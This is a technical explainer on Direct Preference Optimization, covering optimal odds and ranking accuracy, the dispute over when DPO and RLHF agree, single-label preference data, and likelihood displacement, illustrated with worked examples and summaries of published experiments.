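How far should DPO move the odds? Suppose a share $a$ of raters prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and the data contain the pair in both orders in those proportions. With $M$ for the margin, the average loss on the pair is

$$-a \log \sigma(M) - (1-a)\log \sigma(-M).$$

Its derivative with respect to $M$ is $\sigma(M) - a$. The loss is therefore lowest when $\sigma(M) = a$, which means $M = \log \frac{a}{1-a}$. The margin is also $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log-odds and the reference policy's log-odds for the pair. Setting the two expressions equal, dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives

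$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this formula holds for both DPO and RLHF, provided that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimum. If three in four raters prefer an answer, $a/(1-a)$ is 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the correction factor is then $3^{10}$, or 59,049, which is about 11 nats. The table gives the correction in nats for other values.

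| Share of raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 220 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |

The reference policy's probabilities for two long answers can differ by much more than a factor of 59,049, which is about 11 nats. Yang and colleagues measured the log-odds between paired answers under Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a set of pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, and found a standard deviation of 47 nats. If the reference policy gives the rejected answer a lead of 20 nats, an 11-nat correction can satisfy DPO's objective and still leave that answer 9 nats ahead, or about 8,200 times as probable as the preferred one.

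### How far the loss has to fall

The same arithmetic gives the loss at which a ranking flips. If the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability $c$ nats higher than the preferred answer's, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly once it has closed that gap, which takes a margin of $\beta c$. Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that the ranking is correct if and only if the loss on the pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$.

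For $c = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is $-\log \sigma(2)$, about 0.127. Training starts at 0.693, so the loss on this pair can fall by four fifths without changing which answer is more probable. The threshold is about 0.009 for a gap of 47 nats, and about $10^{-20}$ for the VPN example. If 75% of raters prefer the answer, the optimal margin gives a loss of 0.288 on the majority's label, which is still above 0.127. The share would have to exceed 88% for the optimum to reverse a 20-nat gap. If the reference policy already ranks a pair correctly, the ranking stays correct at any loss below 0.693.

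To see how often rankings flip, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell and the margins widened even for most pairs that stayed misranked. Fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly by the step with the lowest validation loss, where training would normally stop. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

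The hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones and had less clear-cut labels. Chen and colleagues print three hard pairs, with reference gaps between 419 and 458 nats and final losses between 0.95 and 3.05. Those losses are above 0.693, which means training had moved even the margin the wrong way on these pairs.

### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy in 16 open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Most of the models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on most datasets. On the HH-RLHF test set, every model scored between 45% and 47%, slightly below chance. The exception was a synthetic dataset, on which most models scored between 75% and 80%.

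Comparing models before and after DPO is more informative, and shows that DPO hardly changed ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 46.5%, up from 46.2% for the fine-tuned model it started from, while Tulu 2 went from 46.7% to 46.1%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 46.0%, which is more evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model writes.

To find out how much of the shortfall DPO's objective could explain, Chen and colleagues used the optimal-odds formula to compute an idealised ranking accuracy. They needed several votes per pair, so they used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, in which four people judged each pair. They treated a unanimous vote as a share of about 99.9%, to avoid dividing by zero, and tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The per-token columns below replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token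 probabilities, which removes the direct penalty on long answers. However, nobody knows how to sample from a model according to these averages.

| Model | Observed | Idealised: median (range) | Observed, per token | Idealised, per token: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
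| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |

The difference between 42% and 99% is an imperfect measure of what DPO training fails to do, because the idealised figure assumes perfect training on these pairs with the true vote shares, whereas the models learned from other data. The idealised figures for whole answers also seem too high. By the formula, the lowest of them, 90%, belongs to $\beta = 10$, where a unanimous vote only doubles the odds. Zephyr's starting model ranked 41.5% of these pairs correctly. For so small a correction to raise that to 90%, nearly half of all pairs would need a reference gap of less than 0.7 nats, which is hard to believe when Yang and colleagues found gaps of tens of nats on comparable data. The count of pairs that flipped during training is better evidence, since it needs no idealised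 benchmark.

DPO can also change rankings much more than it did on HH-RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 80% of RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, and measured how often the model scored the preferred answer higher on the other 20%. This accuracy rose by 56% relative to its starting value. It rose by 14% when they trained on UltraFeedback instead, and fell by 8% when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on UltraFeedback. How many rankings DPO corrects depends heavily on the data and the model.

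### Ranking accuracy and win rate

DPO leaves many rankings wrong, but correcting more of them did not always improve the answers of the one Pythia 2.8B model that Chen and colleagues followed through DPO training. At each stage they measured the model's ranking accuracy and its win rate, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers to training prompts. Both rose early on, while the model's weights were still close to those of the reference policy. Later, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline.

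In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference policy's log-odds in the loss by a constant between 0 and 2. At 0 the reference policy drops out and the loss rewards correct rankings directly, while values above 1 give the reference policy more influence than in ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only when the constant was 1.25 or more. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so the turning point may differ for other models, but they show that a model can rank more pairs correctly while giving worse answers.

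*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, even with unlimited data. Of three possible answers, judges slightly prefer A to B and strongly prefer either to C. The reference policy writes only A and B, and the training pairs come from its own answers, so they never include C. Training could lower the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.03 and that of B from 0.4 to 0.01, leaving 0.96 for C. A would then be 3 times as probable as B, up from 1.5 times, so the ranking would be correct, the margin would be positive and the loss could be lower than before. But the model would write C, the worst answer, 96% of the time. The KL penalty in RLHF would prevent this because it is infinite for any policy that gives positive probability to an answer the reference policy never writes, whereas the DPO loss contains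 no term for C.

### The dispute over when DPO and RLHF agree

In 2026, Yang and colleagues argued that DPO's claim to optimise the same objective as RLHF is only conditionally true. They start from the optimal-odds formula in its logarithmic form, with the reward gap $\Delta r$ in place of $\log \frac{a}{1-a}$ (Bradley-Terry makes the two equal). Their theorem states that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

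$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

For the preferred answer to be the more probable one, the reward gap must be large enough to overcome any preference the reference policy has for the rejected answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of pairs were found to violate this condition.

They also describe how training can stall on such pairs. While the policy's log-odds are above the reference policy's but still below zero, the loss has improved and the ranking is still wrong. The gradient shrinks as the log-odds rise, because it includes the factor $\sigma(-M)$. For a gap of 20 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when the ranking flips. For a gap of 47 nats it falls to about 0.009, so progress just before the flip is very slow.

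Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that RLHF has the same limitation, since its KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference policy. When the condition fails, the optimal RLHF policy also prefers the rejected answer. They regard this as a correct trade-off between reward and penalty, which engineers can see and adjust. They argue that DPO has a different optimum because its loss keeps falling however much more probable the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one.

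But this difference comes from how they count the labels. To prove the "only if" half of the theorem, they take the optimal RLHF policy, make the preferred answer slightly more probable relative to the rejected one, and show that the DPO loss on the pair falls. The calculation includes the pair in one order only, as if no rater had chosen the other answer. Under that assumption the loss also falls for pairs that satisfy the condition, so the argument would prove that DPO never agrees with RLHF. The "if" half uses the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which include minority votes. With those votes in the data, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(M) = a$, and DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whichever answer is more probable, as Chen and colleagues' theorem states.

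The inequality is therefore better read as the condition under which the shared optimum ranks a pair correctly. Even on that reading, the 45.5% figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The average correction $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20 nats, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that small means raters choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time. If 75% of raters preferred the better answer in every pair, the correction would be 11 nats, and about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition if the reference gaps follow a normal curve. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the reference policy probably outweighs the raters' preference in a large minority of pairs.

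Yang and colleagues' repair, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. The resulting loss subtracts an extra term from the margin:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(M - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The policy now needs a wider margin to reach the same loss, especially when the reference policy gives either answer a low probability. They prove that a large enough $\gamma$ gives the correct ranking for every pair in the data. Taken literally, though, the extra term requires a margin that no policy could reach. For a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{60}$. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.25$, so the probabilities were presumably rescaled, in which case the proof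 does not directly cover the method they tested.

In those experiments, CPO modestly outperformed DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The difference grew when Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO between 24% and 28%. This supports the practical part of their argument, that a bad reference policy limits DPO's performance and a larger target margin helps.

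CPO changes the loss on every pair, whereas two other repairs from 2026 act only on pairs in the wrong order. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the problem "premature satisfaction" and replaces the reference policy's log-odds with zero whenever they favour the rejected answer. In the 20-nat example, the loss then starts at 2.13 instead of 0.69, and it reaches 0.69 only when the two answers are equally probable. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the answer the reference policy would write if it chose its most probable token at every step. The penalty no longer applies once the policy ranks the preferred answer higher. Yang and colleagues tried a simple version of clipping the reference log-odds, which scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same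 judge.

### One label per pair

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF depends on having the minority votes, but Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of datasets either used one rater per pair or published only the combined verdict. Every pair in these datasets looks unanimous, whether 51% or 99% of raters would prefer the chosen answer.

If raters always prefer one answer in a pair, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite reward gap. The formula then gives infinite odds, which the policy can match only by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, and *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) restates it. No finite $\beta$ prevents it, because infinity divided by $\beta$ is still infinity, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy close to the reference policy, at least for that pair. If the true share is below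 1 but the data hold a single vote, the policy still moves towards a certainty that the raters do not have.

An explicit reward model trained on the same labels is also pushed towards infinite reward gaps, because its loss has the same form. But RLHF then weighs the trained model's finite rewards against a KL penalty in a separate phase. In DPO, the margins stay finite because training stops early and because one network has to fit all the pairs at once, so opposite labels on similar pairs act a little like conflicting labels on a single pair.

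Azar and colleagues' answer was identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\left(\frac{M}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Here $M/\beta$ is how far the policy's log-odds for the pair have risen above the reference policy's. The loss is lowest when this rise is exactly $1/(2\tau)$, and it increases if the log-odds rise further. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats. Chen and colleagues point out that if the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$, an IPO loss of zero guarantees that the ranking is wrong. Overcoming a 47-nat gap would take a $\tau$ of about 0.01. IPO thus removes the incentive for margins to grow without limit, but the ranking still depends on the reference policy. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, IPO scored below DPO on both benchmarks.

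A single label also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger reward gap makes raters agree more often, so repeated votes could in principle show the size of the gap, but one vote per pair cannot. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) restores this information by subtracting an offset $\Delta$ from the margin inside the loss, which becomes $-\log \sigma(M - \Delta)$. The offset grows with the difference between the two answers' scores, which may come from human ratings or an automatic classifier. By the derivation above, an offset of $\Delta$ raises the optimal log-odds by $\Delta/\beta$, so an offset of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ adds 10 nats.

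They tested the idea by steering GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews, using three dataset sizes. For each run they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model, then picked out the runs that no other run beat on both. Runs with the offset made up 100%, 66% and 100% of these. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, they made up 100%, 100% and 57%. In both tests the score that set the offset was also the measure of success, which favours the method. A summarisation experiment with human ratings avoids that overlap, and the offset version still won more often on average against human-written summaries than the version without it.

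Nath and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated the two answers equally in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If such a pair enters DPO training with one answer marked as preferred, the loss pushes the answers' probabilities apart as strongly as it would for a correct answer and a dangerous one. Nath and colleagues' method omits the comparison for tied pairs and, if both answers are good, trains on one of them.

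Labels may also reflect where answers came from. Suppose a dataset draws its preferred answers from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and its rejected answers independently from another, $\pi_l$. The reward that best explains the labels is then $\log \pi_w(y \mid x)/\pi_l(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more typical an answer is of the first source than of the second. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives this reward and concludes that DPO may therefore deviate from RLHF. If a strong model wrote all the preferred answers and a weak one the rejected answers, DPO would reward any habit that distinguishes the strong model, including those no judge cares about.

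### When no available reward fits the preferences

The optimal-odds formula applies to each pair separately, but a single policy has to satisfy all pairs at once. Whether it can depends on the preferences and the network.

In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula requires a shift of 10 nats for each pair, which is impossible because the shift for A over C is the sum of the other two. If the three pairs are equally common, DPO produces shifts of about 6.8 nats for A over B and for B over C, and 13.6 for A over C, which correspond to predicted preferences of 66%, 66% and 80%. If nearly all the data compare A with C, the shift for that pair is 10 nats and the other two are about 5 each, assuming equal amounts of data for them. So when the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which ones DPO gets wrong depends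 on how often each pair appears in the data.

A network that is not flexible enough has a similar effect even if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Gopalan and colleagues express the resulting fit as a projection, which minimises the following sum over the implicit rewards $r$ that the network can produce:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_r\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of times a pair occurs, $p_{\text{true}}$ is the true preference probability and $p_r$ is the one that $r$ implies. The counts affect the result only if the true reward is out of the network's reach, since otherwise the sum can fall to zero.

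In their example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the policy gives the three answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. If comparisons between the reward-2 and reward-1 answers dominate and $\theta$ reaches 0.5, the reward-3 answer's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.19 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. If comparisons between the reward-2 and reward-3 answers dominate instead, with equally accurate labels, $\theta$ becomes negative and the policy improves.

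To remove this dependence, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the data its own adjustable number. Training adds this number to the answer's implicit reward. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the network cannot represent. A penalty restricts them to patterns that, near the starting point, would not change which policy RLHF chooses. They prove that, for large $\beta$, the method recovers the RLHF policy up to a small error.

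AuxDPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench 2 by 67% relative to its starting value, compared with 56% for DPO. When the training data came from UltraFeedback, the gains were 32% and 14%. AuxDPO also improved the answers that the model wrote itself. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the base model answered 25.4% of questions correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These results fit the theory but do not establish that an inflexible network caused DPO's smaller gains. AuxDPO's extra number for each answer also lets training fit an odd or mistaken label without changing the policy, which could help even a network that can express the true reward.

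## Where does the probability go when the preferred answer loses it?

The margin can widen without the preferred answer gaining any probability, and the preferred answer often loses some, even in ordinary training, which makes only a few passes over the data. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium was trained with DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. After the first pass, the average log-probability was −247.2 nats for the preferred answers and −258.9 for the rejected ones. After 1,000 passes, the figures were −308.3 and −436.9. The gap had grown from 12 nats to 129, but a typical preferred answer had become about $10^{26}$ times less probable.

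Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain the lost probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers that say the opposite. Displacement differs from the ranking failures in the previous section because a preferred answer that has lost probability is often still more probable than the rejected one.

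### One prompt and one token

Researchers had previously attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to the network's limited capacity, to training on many pairs or many tokens, or to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a simpler case, using prompts that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement and answers of a single token. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on just one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and the most notable tokens that gained probability.

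| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
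| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The "other forms" differ from the preferred answer only in a capital letter or a leading space, but the vocabulary treats them as separate tokens. The largest fall, 0.96, was harmless because Llama switched from "Yes" to "yes". When the same model was trained to prefer "Sure", the probability of "Sure" fell by less, but "No" and "Never" became more likely. So the size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm, which depends on what replaces the preferred answer. Answers with the opposite meaning appeared when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

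Razin and colleagues found similar falls when they skipped the initial fine-tuning and when they replaced DPO with IPO, which uses a squared-error loss. Many pairs, long answers and prior fine-tuning may each make displacement worse, but none is necessary for it.

### Why "Yes" gains when "No" beats "Never"

The explanation lies in how a language model computes its probabilities. From the text so far, the network computes a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_z$. The inner product $W_z \cdot h$ is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For two one-token answers, the rescaling cancels:

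$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) \cdot h.$$

A training step widens the gap between the two answers by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This changes the logit of every other token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors $W_z$ point furthest in that direction, whether or not they resemble the preferred answer.

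Suppose that unembeddings have only one dimension, which records how affirmative a token is, and that its value is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives +0.5, which points towards "Yes". Moving $h$ by four times this difference changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +2, −2 and −3.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
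|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.80 | −2 | 0.22 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.15 | −3 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 0.05 | +2 | 0.76 |

Before training, the preferred answer, "No", was 5 times as probable as "Never". It is now 14 times as probable, so the loss has improved, but the model now usually says "Yes". Subtracting the representation of "Never" from that of "No" cancels the negative meaning they share and leaves a direction away from emphatic denial.

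The example keeps the unembeddings fixed. In a real model they have thousands of dimensions and also change during training, which helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem that allows for both. The preferred token's log-probability falls faster when the inner product $W_{y_w} \cdot W_{y_l}$ is larger, and when the unembeddings of other probable tokens align more closely with the difference $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. They also measured real unembeddings and found that this difference often has a large component orthogonal to the preferred token's vector, so tokens unrelated or opposite in meaning can gain probability.

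### The CHES score

In a longer answer, the network predicts each token from a different hidden embedding, so the hidden embeddings matter as well. Write $S_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer and $S_l$ for the sum along the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2.$$

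A higher score means that the model's representations of the two answers are more alike, and their theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. They derived the formula by assuming that training could adjust each hidden embedding freely. Their exact result weights every pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most coefficients were positive in practice, so they set all of them to 1. Computing the score takes a single pass over the dataset, with no training.

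To test the prediction, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately. For all three models, ranking the subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. On the lowest-scoring pairs, preferred answers gained probability. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the inner product of the two answers' last hidden embeddings, failed to predict displacement.

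Part of this success may come from length. More than 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to $S_w \cdot S_l$ and raises the score. The rejected answer was often longer in high-scoring pairs. Razin and colleagues therefore divide by the answers' lengths when they use CHES to filter data.

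CHES predicts how much probability the preferred answer loses but not which answers gain it. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, argue that most of it goes to whichever answer was already the most probable. Softmax gives a reason to expect this, because if a step lowers the logits of two answers and leaves the rest unchanged, the probabilities of the rest all grow by the same factor. A 20% increase adds 0.1 to a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0002 to a probability of 0.001.

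They tested this by asking Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12. From 500 sampled answers, they took the five most probable correct ones as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected, leaving the single most probable answer out of both groups. DPO raised the probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. One prompt cannot establish a general rule, and the embedding geometry shows that other logits change too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists the same concentration on already-favoured outputs as one of three patterns of probability loss. The others are a fall in the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, and an especially severe fall for answers that were improbable to begin with.

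### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The most worrying evidence comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two answers from the model itself and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and when both answers were of the same kind, a small reward model chose between them.

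The models were trained only to refuse, but their refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. The models were already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer one refusal over another makes compliance more likely. Results were similar when the preferred answer was picked at random from two answers of the same kind, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop.

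Pairs of two harmful answers also contributed to the drop in refusals. The refusal rate fell whether Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

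A common repair is to add a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards the model for making preferred answers probable. This also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The choice of data also mattered. When the training data consisted of answers from many different models, labelled by people, preferred answers gained probability and the models did not become less safe.

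The experiment shows that displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. The conditions for this arise easily, because engineers often sample both answers from the current model, and a model that already behaves well will often produce two good ones. But the experiment covers two fairly small models and one kind of behaviour, in which harmful answers are easy to classify. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement always occurs, and they take DPO's success at general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

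### Does the average have to fall?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues offer a less alarming explanation, in which some decline is a normal consequence of training. They consider the average implicit reward over answers drawn from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

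The average is therefore negative whenever the two policies differ. The usual procedure also fine-tunes the reference policy on the preferred answers before DPO begins. If this fine-tuning succeeds completely, the preferred answers are a typical sample of what the reference policy produces, and their average log-probability is already as high as it can be. Any change DPO then makes to the policy's output distribution must lower that average.

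In the summarisation runs, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers declined when DPO followed fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning first, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero.

This accounts well for a general decline, including in runs that turn out well, but it does not explain why any particular preferred answer loses probability. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log-ratio under the reference policy is −0.31, even though the preferred answer has gained. The argument about preferred answers is also weaker when another model wrote them and the reference policy never learned to imitate that model closely. Nor does the identity show where the probability goes, since it holds whether the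 probability moves to a paraphrase or to a harmful reply. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without prior fine-tuning, so a reference policy fitted to the preferred answers cannot be the whole cause.

### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition for each pair and each training step. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters, and $g_l$ the gradient of the rejected answer's. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so to a first approximation

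$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) = C\left(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ appears in both lines, so each answer's change depends on the other's gradient. They call this gradient entanglement. Three made-up cases, with $C = 1$, cover the possibilities.

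| $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | 3 |

The gap widens in every row because its change is $C\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The preferred answer loses probability when the inner product exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, and the rejected answer gains probability when the inner product exceeds $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$. The last row is dangerous in safety training, where the rejected answer may be one that the model should never give. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues used losses of this type on a dataset of Reddit summaries and saw the two probabilities fall together in some cases and rise together in others. They report that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which makes a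 joint fall more likely. The gradient of a longer answer is a sum over more tokens, which may be why long rejected answers scored so high on CHES.

One of their theorems proves that DPO always raises the preferred answer's probability when both answers are single tokens, which seems to contradict the "No" and "Never" results. But the theorem assumes that training changes only the network's final layer, not the hidden embedding, so only the two labelled tokens' logits move. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embedding change, which shifts the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

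### Pairs that differ in one step

Two solutions to a mathematics problem may be identical except for one digit that makes one of them wrong. Such pairs are the clearest for a judge to label, because only correctness differs. They are also the hardest for DPO, because its loss pushes up the probability of every token in the correct solution while pushing down the probability of nearly the same tokens in the wrong one.

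Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse this case in three parts. Tokens before the difference have the same context in both answers, so training raises and lowers their probability equally, and the effects cancel. At the difference, the correct token gains probability and the wrong one loses it. The problem arises after the difference, where both answers contain the same tokens in slightly different contexts.

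Suppose a later token has a probability of 0.95 after the correct digit and 0.85 after the wrong one, since correct working makes the next line easier to predict. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, so the preferred solution pushes the logit up by 0.05 and the rejected one pushes it down by 0.15. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, both pushes affect the token in both solutions, and the net effect is downward. The table adds up the changes in log-probability for a step of size 1, assuming 100 such tokens after the differing digit, one alternative to each token, and initial probabilities of 0.6 for the correct digit and 0.3 for the wrong one.

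| Part of the solution | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the difference | 0 | 0 |
| The differing digit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 100 shared tokens afterwards | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Whole solution | −0.3 | −4.3 |

The correct solution has become less probable even though its correct digit has become more probable. If the digits came last, there would be no shared tokens after them and the preferred solution would gain probability. The effect is worst when an early error is followed by pages of similar working.

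To test this, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two answers were "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer gained probability. When the answers were longer phrases that began with these words and were otherwise identical, the preferred answer lost probability, and it lost more when the phrase was longer. The token-level gradients of the two sentiment words pointed in opposite directions, while those of the identical words pointed in the same direction, in some cases almost exactly.

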